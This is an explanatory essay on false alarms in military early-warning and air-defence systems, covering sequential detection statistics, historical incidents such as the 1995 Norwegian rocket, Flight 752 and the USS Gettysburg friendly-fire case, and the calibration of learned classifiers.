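Suppose each look gives a score centred on 0 for a harmless object and on 1 for an attack, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so a single look provides little evidence. A score *s* adds *s* − 0.5 to the total, so on average each look raises the total by 0.5 if there is an attack and lowers it by 0.5 if there is none. For a false-alarm probability of one in a million and a miss probability of 1%, the boundaries are 13.8 and −4.6. By Wald's approximations, the system needs about 27 looks on average to recognise an attack and 9 to dismiss a harmless object. A test with a fixed number of looks would need about 50 in either case.

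Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, their review of the field, that no other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer looks on average. This holds only if the looks are independent and follow the same distribution. A designer who wants a quicker answer therefore has to tolerate more errors. Allowing one false alarm per thousand harmless objects instead of one per million lowers the upper boundary to 6.9, and the system then recognises an attack after about 14 looks.

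### Watching an empty sky

Wald's test suits an object that is either harmless or hostile from the first observation. But an early-warning sensor may monitor an empty sky for years before an attack begins, and nobody knows when that will be. Statisticians call the problem of detecting such a change quickest detection. The aim is to raise the alarm as soon as possible after the change while keeping false alarms rare before it.

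The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution in 1954 for quality control in factories. His rule, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), uses the same running total as Wald's but resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative. Without the reset, a long quiet period would push the total so low that it would take a long time to rise again during an attack. The alarm sounds when the total passes a single boundary. Halme and Koivunen (2026) point out in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that an earlier method was slow to detect small changes because it used only the latest measurement.

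Let γ be the average number of looks between false alarms. Setting the boundary at ln γ guarantees at least that average. If *I* is the information per look, meaning the average amount by which a look at a real attack raises the total, then

delay ≈ ln γ / *I*.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors by language models, explains that the system must collect ln γ units of evidence before it may stop, and that each look supplies *I* of them. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), the American statistician Gary Lorden showed that Page's rule approaches the shortest possible worst-case delay as false alarms become rarer.

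In the example above, *I* is 0.5. If the sensor looks once a second, the formula gives these results:

| Delay after an attack begins | Average looks between false alarms | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| about 41 looks | 1 billion | 32 years |
| about 28 looks | 1 million | 12 days |
| about 14 looks | 1,000 | 17 minutes |

Cutting the delay from about 41 looks to 28 makes false alarms a thousand times more frequent. A commander who asks for an answer 14 seconds sooner, which might seem like a small request, turns a once-in-a-career false alarm into one that happens every other week.

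The formula is an approximation that works best when false alarms are rare. Halme and Koivunen tested it by simulation on a weaker signal, which shifts scores by only half a standard deviation. The information per look was 0.125, and the delay rose linearly with ln γ, as the theory predicts. At that rate, making false alarms ten times rarer takes about 18 more looks, compared with fewer than 5 in the example above.

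Better sensors can shorten the delay without allowing more false alarms. For bell-curve scores, the information per look, *I*, grows with the square of the distance between the average scores of attacks and harmless objects. If engineers double that distance, *I* rises from 0.5 to 2, and the delay falls from about 41 looks to about 10, while the false alarm rate stays at one in a billion looks.

### Three detections in five looks

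Many radars use a simpler rule that requires *M* detections in *N* looks, such as the tracking rule of three contacts in five sweeps. Endresen and Hedemark (1961), of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, called it the double-threshold method because engineers choose both the signal strength that counts as a detection and the number of detections that counts as a target.

If each look independently has a probability *p* of producing a false detection, the probability of at least *M* false detections in *N* looks is roughly *p*^*M* multiplied by the number of ways to pick *M* looks out of *N*. There are ten ways to pick three looks out of five, and also ten ways to pick two. With *p* = 0.001, a rule that requires three detections in five looks therefore gives a false track with probability 10 × 0.001³, or about 1 in 100 million. A rule that requires two detections in five looks gives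 one with probability 10 × 0.001², or about 1 in 100,000.

Requiring two radar detections instead of three to declare a track saves little time and makes false alarms a thousand times more frequent. If each look has an 80% chance of detecting a real missile, the second detection comes after 2.5 looks on average and the third after 3.75. For a radar that tests a million separate patches of sky, requiring two detections produces about ten false tracks every five sweeps, while requiring three produces one every 500 sweeps.

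A rule that accepts any single detection is the extreme case. *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025), a study of ship detection by satellite radar, calculates that a sensor with a 37% chance of detecting a ship in one look has a 99% chance of detecting it at least once in ten. But the chance of a false alarm also grows with each look. If the false-alarm probability per look is *p* = 0.001, ten looks produce at least one false alarm about 1% of the time.

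Engineers can reach the same overall false-alarm rate with different combinations of single-look threshold and required number of detections. Lecture notes from Purdue University recommend choosing the combination that detects the most real targets. For a rate of 1 in 100 million, engineers could require two detections in five looks and set the threshold so high that noise passes it only three times in 100,000. They could also require five detections in five looks and let noise pass 2.5% of the time, but then no track can form before the fifth look.

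All these figures assume that an error in one look does not make an error in the next more likely. This is often nearly true of random noise, but not of a persistent fault. A damaged component or a steady source of interference can put the same false echo on the screen in every sweep, so the second and third detections do not confirm the first. If such a fault affected even one in a million five-look windows, the three-in-five rule would give false tracks about a hundred times as often as calculated, and a five-in-five rule would give almost as many. Wald's and Page's tests have the same weakness. If a fault makes every harmless score look like an attack score, the running total will eventually pass any boundary, so raising the boundary only delays the alarm.

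### The minutes that launch on warning leaves

Launch on warning is a policy of firing nuclear missiles in retaliation while the attacker's missiles are still in the air. It appeals to states with missile silos that an attack could destroy. The alternative, which strategists call riding out an attack, is to wait for the explosions and retaliate with whatever survives.

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. American crews can reportedly launch their own land-based missiles within five minutes of a presidential order, which leaves at most 25 minutes for sensors to detect the attack, officers to check the warning and the president to decide. A missile from a submarine in the Barents Sea could reach the Russian mainland in about ten minutes. If Russian crews also need five minutes to launch, only about five remain for detection, checks and the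 decision. A Chatham House study of the 1983 Soviet false alarm cites an estimate that officers had 8 to 15 minutes for checks.

The quickest-detection formula shows how much that range could affect the rate of false alarms. In an invented example, a warning system gets a new look every 20 seconds, and each look supplies 0.5 units of information. If the alarm has to come within eight minutes, the system has 24 looks and will raise a false alarm about every five weeks on average. With 15 minutes, it has 45 looks and will average more than 3,000 years between false alarms.

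No real warning system is that reliable, because the calculation covers only random noise. In practice, false alarms are more likely to come from a fault that persists or from an unusual object that looks like a missile for several minutes. Extra looks help with such an object only once it does something a missile would not.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northwestern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, climbed to 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the US military's European Command. It was much larger than earlier Norwegian research rockets. Its radar signature at the Olenegorsk early-warning station in the Russian Arctic resembled that of a Trident II, a nuclear missile carried by American submarines.

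Russian officers worried that a nuclear attack might begin with a single high-altitude explosion to blind their radars. A lone rocket on a steep path fitted that fear, although one missile would otherwise be an odd way to start a nuclear war. No number of early observations could distinguish such an attack from a harmless launch. The useful evidence came later, when the rocket's path showed that it was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, 24 minutes after launch.

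Chatham House found that Russia's early-warning satellites had worked correctly. The operators had not received notice of a harmless flight, as with the border agency's drone near Fort Hancock. The Norwegian foreign ministry had sent a notice to Russia and other neighbours on 21 December 1994, giving the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch period from 15 January to 10 February. It could not give an exact time because the launch depended on the weather. According to some accounts, the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass the letter on to the military, while an American senator said it had got lost in the mail.

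How close this came to a nuclear launch is disputed. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects Western and Russian accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". He said President Boris Yeltsin opened the Cheget, the briefcase a Russian president can use to authorise a nuclear launch, while facing what seemed a real threat. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control expert, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin had only a few minutes to decide and that "we believe" his senior officers had advised him to launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says that Russia put its strategic forces on high alert and that Cold War procedures for launch on warning still applied.

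Russian specialists tend to rate the danger much lower. Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a defence ministry research institute, said he saw no danger, "none at all". Pavel Podvig, a leading expert on Russian nuclear forces, gave the incident "3 out of 10". He thought the alarm had probably reached the command centre of the early-warning forces but not Yeltsin. He added that the Russian system was not designed to launch in response to a single missile and that standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil.

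Yeltsin said that he had used the briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his generals. His testimony is first-hand, but he had a motive to exaggerate. Within two days the newspaper Kommersant suggested that the story served to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power while the war in Chechnya was making the Russian army look weak. Izvestia later reported a second motive, which was that the early-warning forces wanted to prove their worth and avoid a merger with the missile forces. Podvig finds it "quite plausible" that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, takes a middle position. In his account, computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and the alert passed automatically up to the briefcase, but the alert level fell within minutes and the warning reportedly never reached the crews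 at the missile bases.

Podvig's main argument would hold even if Yeltsin opened the briefcase that day. If the procedure was to wait for explosions, a false warning could have led to a conference but not a launch. The Center's claim about launch on warning contradicts this, and Russia has published too little to show which is right. Podvig relies partly on unnamed people who knew the system, and a president under pressure might have broken with procedure. Still, the alarmed accounts offer little evidence that anyone prepared a launch against a single rocket, so the danger was probably much smaller than Pry believed.

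The error is less disputed. If Sokov is right, a machine made the first classification, almost certainly using fixed rules rather than a learned classifier, and sent it to higher levels without waiting for a person. People corrected it because they had several minutes and the tracking data kept improving.

### Is the speed necessary?

Air defenders often have little choice but to respond quickly. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it comes over the horizon, about 28 kilometres away. At three times the speed of sound, the missile arrives roughly 28 seconds later. A hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, covers 100 kilometres in about a minute. Defenders may have even less time against rockets and shells fired from a few kilometres away, as with Iron Dome's five-second decision.

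Attackers can also overwhelm a defence by firing many missiles at once (a saturation attack). Suppose 30 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs five seconds to approve each interception. The operator can approve only 12, so the other 18 get through even if every approval is correct. Requiring human approval for each shot then means accepting most of the damage, which is the best argument for letting a machine fire on its own during a heavy attack.

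Critics reply that the time available depends partly on earlier choices. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres can in principle detect the same low-flying missile from about 400 kilometres away, which gives the ship more than six minutes instead of 28 seconds. If short-range interceptors back up long-range ones, operators can require stronger evidence before firing the long-range ones, because the short-range ones may still stop a missile that gets through. Even a Patriot crew that believes an anti-radiation missile is coming can switch off its radar, though it then loses track of everything else, and some missiles store the location of the signal's source.

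These remedies have limits. Radar aircraft are expensive and vulnerable, a large enough attack can exhaust every layer, and there is no room for a second layer between a border village and a mortar a few kilometres away. Interception therefore still requires some speed, because a correct identification that comes after the last chance to fire is the same as a miss.

Retaliation, by contrast, can wait until after the first explosions if enough of the state's weapons survive. The harm from a miss, *M*, is then only the additional weapons that the state loses by waiting, while the harm from a false alarm, *A*, may be a nuclear war that nobody intended. A high *A*/*M* requires a very high threshold. Submarines at sea are hard to find, so a state that has them can wait for proof. A White House official said in 1997 that American policy was to confirm an attack by "actual detonations" before retaliating,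 although the United States had the technical ability to launch on warning.

A 1981 American directive instructed the armed forces to be ready to send up bombers, which a president can recall, but not to rely on launching nuclear weapons irrevocably on warning. A reversible step can have a much lower threshold than an irreversible one, because a false alarm then wastes fuel and raises some tension rather than destroying a city. In a crisis the tension may matter more, because the other side can see the bombers take off.

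Supporters of launch on warning doubt that a country can always wait to retaliate. A first strike might kill the leaders who would order retaliation or cut their links to the submarines. The attacker could also explode warheads high above the missile fields every minute or so to stop surviving missiles from being launched. These dangers are greatest for states with small or exposed arsenals. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the more a country fears losing its ability to strike back, the more attractive it will find risky forms of automation. China may be an example. The Pentagon has reported that China is moving towards launch on warning, and some analysts see this as a response to American missile defences and precise conventional weapons that threaten its ability to retaliate.

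Horowitz and colleagues also warn that pressure to fight at machine speed could lead to unintended escalation. But they see that automation can also give people more time to check a warning, by processing sensor data faster or carrying a leader's orders more reliably. In the invented warning system above, which looks once every 20 seconds, saving a minute elsewhere would allow three more looks and reduce false alarms from random noise by a factor of about four and a half.

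## Why a threshold does not protect against sensor faults

Waiting for more sensor readings reduces false alarms from random noise because a chance spike seldom repeats, but it may not filter out a faulty sensor's error, which can repeat for hours. Raising the threshold does not help either if the error produces a strong, steady signal, because thresholds are designed to let such signals through.

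### Five sources of a false threat

A score can pass the threshold for any of five reasons when nobody is attacking.

| Source | Example | Effect of a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Chance peaks in a radar receiver | False alarms fall steeply, by an amount engineers can calculate |
| Harmless objects | Birds, balloons, airliners | Some drop out, but close lookalikes remain |
| Natural events | The rising Moon, a burst of radio waves from the Sun | Small, because the signal can be very strong |
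| Equipment faults | A radar that gives wrong bearings | Small or none, because false data can look perfect |
| Deliberate deception | Decoys or false signals | Small, because the enemy can aim to exceed the threshold |

The categories overlap. If Postol was right about Patriot's ghost tracks, a harmless aircraft and interference between radars produced them together.

In the earlier bell-curve example, a well-chosen threshold of 4 lets through 32 harmless objects in a million. Suppose a fault adds 5 to every score, which is the difference between the average scores of harmless objects and attacks. Harmless objects would then score as attacks did before the fault, and 84% of them would pass. Operators would have to raise the threshold to 9 to get back to 32 in a million. If they left it there after the fault was repaired, the system would detect only 32 attacks in a million.

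Setting a very strict threshold in advance does not solve the problem. Let α be the probability that noise causes a false alarm in a given hour, *f* the probability of a fault in that hour, and *q* the probability that a fault pushes the score over the threshold. When all of these false alarms are rare, their total probability is roughly

α + *f* × *q*.

If α is one in a million, *f* is one in 10,000 and *q* is one half, the total false-alarm rate is 51 in a million. Making noise alarms a thousand times rarer only lowers it to just over 50 in a million. An engineer who calculates the rate from noise alone would underestimate it by a factor of about 50 in the first case and 50,000 in the second.

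Faults also limit how strong the evidence from a single sensor can be. Let *f* now be the probability that a fault is present when the sensor observes an object. If the fault is as likely to produce the data *x* as an attack is, P(*x* | no attack) is at least *f* × P(*x* | attack), so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*f*. With *f* at one in 10,000, even a flawless missile track has a likelihood ratio of at most 10,000. That is more than enough if the best threshold is 100, but a commander considering nuclear retaliation might need a ratio of a million. Reaching it would require other evidence that the same fault could not have corrupted. In 1980, a failing computer chip at NORAD produced convincing but false missile data.

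Deception is harder to put into such a formula than component failure, because an enemy chooses the moment and can learn from how the defence responds. The enemy may want to hide a real attack, make the defenders waste interceptors or provoke them into firing on their own side. Past experience is therefore a poor guide to how likely deception is today, and a defender who raises the threshold may then face stronger false signals.

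### The Moon and the Sun

On 5 October 1960, a new American missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, detected the Moon rising over Norway. NORAD's computers reportedly indicated a missile attack with near certainty. The echo was real, but the system miscalculated its distance. An echo from a missile up to 5,000 kilometres away returns within about a thirtieth of a second. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, by which time the radar has sent many more pulses. If the processor matches the echo to one of those later pulses, the Moon appears to be a few thousand kilometres away.

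Officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. A higher threshold would have been a poor safeguard against a reflector as large as the Moon. A table of its position, which astronomers can predict years ahead, would have been much better.

The solar storm of May 1967 caused a different kind of error. Radio waves from a solar flare disrupted American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England, which all had the Sun in view. The radars appeared to be jammed rather than to be detecting missiles, and officers who suspected the Soviet Union began to prepare aircraft for possible action. Military solar forecasters explained the disturbance in time. The trouble at all three sites had a single cause, but because the sites were far apart, it might have looked like strong confirmation of hostile action.

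### Flight 752

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran launched ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian commanders expected a counterstrike. They put their air defences on the highest alert and positioned mobile missile units around Tehran, but the authorities kept the capital's international airport open. Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off at 6:12 a.m. Less than three minutes later, a crew of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired the first of two missiles at it. All 176 people on board died.

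The crew was operating a Tor, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles. The display shows correct compass directions only if the system is aligned to north. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), someone failed to align the system properly after the unit moved, which added 107 degrees to every bearing. Iran's final report in March 2021 gave the error as 105 degrees.

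The airliner was southeast of the unit, at a bearing of 143 degrees, and flying northwest. The operator saw a target at 250 degrees, flying northeast. An aircraft leaving Tehran's airport therefore looked like something approaching Tehran from the direction of Iraq, where an American attack might come from. The error was the same in every radar sweep, so measuring the bearing again would have given the same wrong result.

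The operator detected the target at 6:13:56. About 25 seconds later, he tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He decided that the target was a threat and launched a missile at 6:14:41, about 45 seconds after detection, then a second 30 seconds later. The Iranian investigators give these times to within three seconds. They add that an operator who could not reach the centre and had received no order was not authorised to fire.

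General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had "10 seconds to decide". That seems to conflict with the 45 seconds in the official timeline, unless Hajizadeh started counting when the operator gave up on reaching the centre. Hajizadeh also said that the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned all units. No American counterstrike came, so those warnings were apparently also false. They would have raised the operator's estimate of the base rate of missiles before he saw flight 752.

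The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reports that, according to missile experts, the misalignment should not have affected the target's apparent speed or rate of climb. An airliner climbing after take-off behaves differently from an incoming cruise missile, so waiting longer might have helped by revealing the climb, though the investigators did not know how precisely this Tor displayed altitude.

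The airliner's transponder was also working, but the Canadian team's experts said that Russian identification equipment may query aircraft on a different frequency band from civilian transponders. In that case, even a properly aligned Tor would have received no answer. Both the Iranian and Canadian accounts describe a human operator who misjudged the target on a display that showed the wrong direction for it. Neither suggests that a learned classifier was involved.

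### The objections to Iran's account

Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021) says that Iran blamed the misaligned radar and the operator in its final report, and that Canada responded that the report "appears incomplete". Iran International reported that Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called the report a "cynical attempt to hide the true reasons".

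The Canadian investigators, who had access to classified intelligence, accepted part of the Iranian explanation. They thought the misalignment was likely and that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. They found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack or ordered him to fire. They objected mainly that Iran treated one man's actions as the cause and excluded the rest of the military from its safety investigation.

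The Canadian experts also doubted Iran's account of how the misalignment arose and persisted. Iran said that the unit had moved about 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. and then stayed on standby until 6:07, five minutes before flight 752 took off. The experts said that such a short move would not normally require a new alignment. They also found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert would leave its radar inactive for over an hour.

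Four airliners left the airport after the Tor unit moved and before flight 752 took off. If the unit's radar was on, each of them should also have appeared to come from the southwest, giving the unit's commanders several chances to notice the error. If the radar was off, commanders allowed the unit to start operating beside a busy airport without checking its radar picture against known traffic. The Government of Canada infers from normal military practice that the radar was on, but has published no direct record of this. Its criticism of the command structure holds in either case.

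Iran had introduced one safeguard that applied to the flight. From about 4 a.m., airliners leaving the airport needed military clearance before starting their engines, so that the air-defence network would know about them. Flight 752 received this clearance, but Iran has not explained whether the information reached the Tor crew or their immediate commanders.

Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had blocked the operator's message. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and considered an overload more likely, although it could not confirm that there had been an outage. A high alert makes every unit report more often, so the link that operators need to check a target may become overloaded just when they are most inclined to see threats.

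### USS Gettysburg

Faults on the American cruiser USS Gettysburg hid the evidence that aircraft were friendly. The ship was responsible for the air defence of the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, American aircraft were returning from operations against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis had responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones around that time, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

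The Gettysburg then fired at two F/A-18s approaching the carrier to land. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target and fell into the sea. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it, according to a Marine Corps Times article on the investigation the Navy released in December 2025.

Several sources of information had failed or weakened at once. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes frequent, intermittent faults in the ship's "identification friend or foe" system. The system sometimes displayed old data, failed to show replies in the encrypted Mode 5, or did not match replies to tracks on the network ships use to share radar data. Link 16, the data link that carries the positions of friendly aircraft, had repeatedly dropped out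 over the preceding weeks.

That night, Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. It had apparently been back for more than two hours when the ship fired, but investigators still listed a problem with the aircraft's position reports among the deficiencies. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. The early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems too.

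*U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that the watch also changed in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The War Zone reported that the sailors on watch when the ship fired did not know the identification system was malfunctioning. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The F/A-18s appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

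This ignorance made a missing reply seem much stronger evidence than it was. With the invented figures used for the Tornado, silence after a working challenge has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of a missile. But if the ship's own equipment cannot receive or display replies, every friendly aircraft appears silent too, and the ratio falls to 1, which means silence provides no evidence either way. A crew unaware of the fault overrates the evidence a hundredfold for every friendly aircraft at once.

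The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both the identification system and Link 16 were working, along with distractions on watch. But they held the commanding officer responsible for the decision to fire, which they found wrong given the "totality of information" available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes them as calling the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". According to The Washington Times (2025), several pieces of data should have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly.

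It is less clear how much the equipment contributed. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only human and organisational causes: too little joint training, crew members who did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough, and poor cohesion in the strike group. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. The Aviationist even says that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also lists several malfunctions.

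A Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem affected other ships, and the Navy said it had spent over $55 million since the incident fixing deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that links the ship's radar and weapons. The equipment is therefore hard to dismiss as a cause. Other crews apparently operated with similar faults without shooting down their own aircraft, which supports the Navy's emphasis on training. They may also have been lucky not to have so many failures at once.

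A voice call of "Stop shooting at us" came over the radio, but according to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. Each fault might have been tolerable on its own, but nobody had set a limit on how many could accumulate before the ship needed stronger evidence to fire.

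### Checking the sensors before trusting the score

A system can guard against sensor faults only if it checks its sensors separately from computing the score. A health check compares a sensor's output with something that people have confirmed or other instruments have measured. A Tor crew could check its alignment against one scheduled airliner whose position the command centre had confirmed. A cruiser's crew could challenge an aircraft known to be friendly, such as the helicopter that was landing on the Gettysburg, and see whether the reply appeared. Software can also reject data that are too old, which would catch some of the stale identification displays.

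These checks also miss some faults and raise false alarms. An intermittent fault may disappear during the test, and the Tornado's transponder had passed a check on the ground before it failed to protect the aircraft. A very sensitive check may flag a healthy sensor as faulty during an attack. The result also has to reach whoever makes the decision. Some people on the Gettysburg knew about the identification faults, but the sailors on watch when the ship fired did not. A permanent warning beside every "unknown" track would have been harder to miss.

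When a check fails, the system can keep running and lose only the permissions that depend on the failed input. For example, a Tor that has just moved could search and track but not fire until its picture matched the command centre's on at least one known aircraft. If the radar was on after 4:54, any of the four earlier departures would have served as the test. If Iran is right about the standby period, flight 752 might have been the first suitable aircraft, and the crew would have been measuring its position instead of preparing to shoot it down.

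A fail-safe default determines what happens when an expected input does not arrive. Iran's rule had a cautious default, because the operator was not allowed to fire if the coordination centre did not answer. But the launcher worked without the centre's consent, so the operator could fire anyway. A technical lock would have prevented this, but it would also have left the unit defenceless whenever the link failed.

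The safe default therefore depends on which error would do more harm. Holding fire is usually safer for a launcher next to an open airport, but a ship may be lost if it holds fire when a real missile is seconds away. Designers of a "fail-safe" system still have to decide whether a mistaken shot or a missed threat is worse, as they do when they set the threshold.

### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

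Faulty sensors often recover for a moment and then fail again. If a weapon has permission to fire whenever data quality is above a single threshold, small fluctuations around that threshold can switch the permission on and off repeatedly. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, a rule that requires more evidence to restore a permission than to withdraw it. A thermostat may similarly turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it does not switch constantly around 20.

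Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, applies this idea to autonomous weapons in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. His example is a loitering munition, which circles an area while it searches for a target. Its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures the view, so the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then one clean position update arrives. If the software restores permission at once, it gives that single reading more weight than the previous half-minute of bad ones.

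Oktenli argues that permissions should narrow immediately but return only after at least one of three conditions is met: valid data have persisted, an independent source has confirmed them, or an operator has given new input. He would also tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it, so that the permission would lapse if the target track, navigation data or software version changed before the weapon fired. He does not propose one waiting time for every weapon, because a short-range defence facing many missiles has different needs from a munition searching near civilians.

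Requiring ten clean readings in a row can make an accidental return of permission very unlikely while delaying a recovered weapon by around ten seconds. Suppose interference leaves only a 20% chance of a clean reading in any second, independently of the others. If one clean reading is enough to restore permission, the average wait is five seconds. If ten in a row are required, the average wait is about 141 days. A healthy sensor that gives clean readings 99% of the time meets the same requirement in about 10.6 seconds on average.

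The calculation fails if the readings are not independent. A misaligned radar can give stable data indefinitely, and an enemy who could produce one second of clean data might be able to produce ten. A waiting time therefore protects against intermittent faults but not steady ones. Oktenli's other conditions, independent confirmation or a new human decision, matter more for steady faults.

An enemy could exploit this caution. If poor data remove a weapon's permission to fire, continuous jamming creates an area in which the weapon cannot attack. Slow recovery makes this worse because the defender loses additional time after each brief interruption. In the example above, someone who could spoil one reading every nine seconds would prevent permission from ever returning.

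Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors and communications, and that leaving a weapon with full authority "converts uncertainty into permission". He wants designers to agree beforehand on a minimum set of functions that the weapon keeps when its data is poor. It might still navigate, follow a target, relay information or return to a designated area. It might also keep permission to attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, and need outside confirmation for the rest. He adds that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate, so a weapon that regains full permission after one good reading would let the enemy influence when the weapon may fire.

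The reply is convincing for a weapon that can wait. A loitering munition that holds fire may miss an opportunity, but it can keep watching or come back. The reply is weaker for a ship's last line of defence, where tracking an incoming missile is of little use if the ship cannot shoot at it. Oktenli partly concedes this by allowing different recovery rules, but he does not say how much evidence a jammed ship should need. That depends on the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm, and on whether the ship has a second sensor that the jamming does not affect.

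The proposal is also supported by argument rather than experiment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which describes a related design for AI agents outside the military, has the same limitation. It proposes that an agent whose behaviour becomes unreliable should receive narrower tasks, lower limits or more approval requirements instead of an automatic shutdown, but it does not test this response. For weapons, engineers could inject artificial faults and interference and record when the weapon loses and regains each permission. A useful trial would count both the false engagements that slow recovery prevents and the real attacks that get through while the weapon waits.

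## When the score comes from a learned classifier

Even with healthy sensors, a threshold on a learned classifier's score can let through far more false alarms than its designers calculated. A speed threshold of 50 metres per second has a fixed meaning, but how often a classifier is right at a score of 0.9 depends on its training data and on how closely the present scene resembles that data.

### From an image to a score

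Most image classifiers are neural networks, programs that pass data through a series of layers. A camera image enters as a grid of brightness values. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and usually sets negative results to zero. After training, early layers tend to respond to edges and later ones to larger shapes. The last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each class the designers chose, such as drone, bird or airliner. Radar data can go through the same steps once a processor has turned the echoes into an image or a chart of how their frequency changes over time.

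A formula called softmax then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the logits are 4 for drone, 1.5 for bird and 0.5 for airliner, the score for drone is

e^4 / (e^4 + e^1.5 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.90.

This calculation does not ensure that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. The three scores must add up to 1 even if the object is a balloon, for which the network has no class. Training can also inflate the scores, because it adjusts the weights to raise the correct class's score on labelled examples. Once the network classifies an example correctly, larger logits still push that score closer to 1 without making the network right more often.

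The probability that an object with a given score is a drone also depends on the base rate. Suppose half the training images showed drones, and that in a set with that mix, 90% of images scoring 0.9 showed a drone. That score then has a likelihood ratio of 9. If only one in 1,000 objects over a border is a drone, then by Bayes' rule an object scoring 0.9 has about a 0.9% chance of being one.

### Stated confidence and observed accuracy

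A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the objects to which it gives a confidence of *p*, a share *p* should really belong to the class it names. To check this, engineers run the classifier on labelled examples that it did not train on, group the results by confidence and count the correct ones. Here is an invented result for 1,000 objects:

| Stated confidence | Objects | Average confidence | Share correct |
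|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 100 | 65% | 58% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 150 | 75% | 64% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 85% | 70% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 450 | 96% | 80% |

A commander who set the threshold at 0.9 would expect about 18 wrong classifications among the 450 objects that pass, and would get 90.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of objects in each group. It is 0.13 in the table. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of classifiers for satellite and aerial images, points out that a useless program can do well on this measure. If one object in 1,000 is a drone, a program that gives every object a drone score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a drone from a bird.

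Measured calibration error can also depend on how engineers take the average. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) tested a detector, a program that draws boxes around objects and scores each box, on infrared images from drones flying at 60 to 130 metres, where a typical person is 12 pixels wide and 19 high. When they weighted every detection equally, the low-contrast images, in which people stood out least from the background, had the lowest calibration error, at 0.039 compared with 0.074 for the high-contrast images. When they weighted every image equally, the low-contrast images had the highest error, at 0.073 compared with 0.062.

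The reversal came from false detections, which made up 79% of all detections in the low-contrast images. Many had very low scores, which counted as nearly correct and lowered the average error. Air defences also observe far more harmless objects than threats, so a good overall calibration figure could hide large errors near the threshold, where they matter most.

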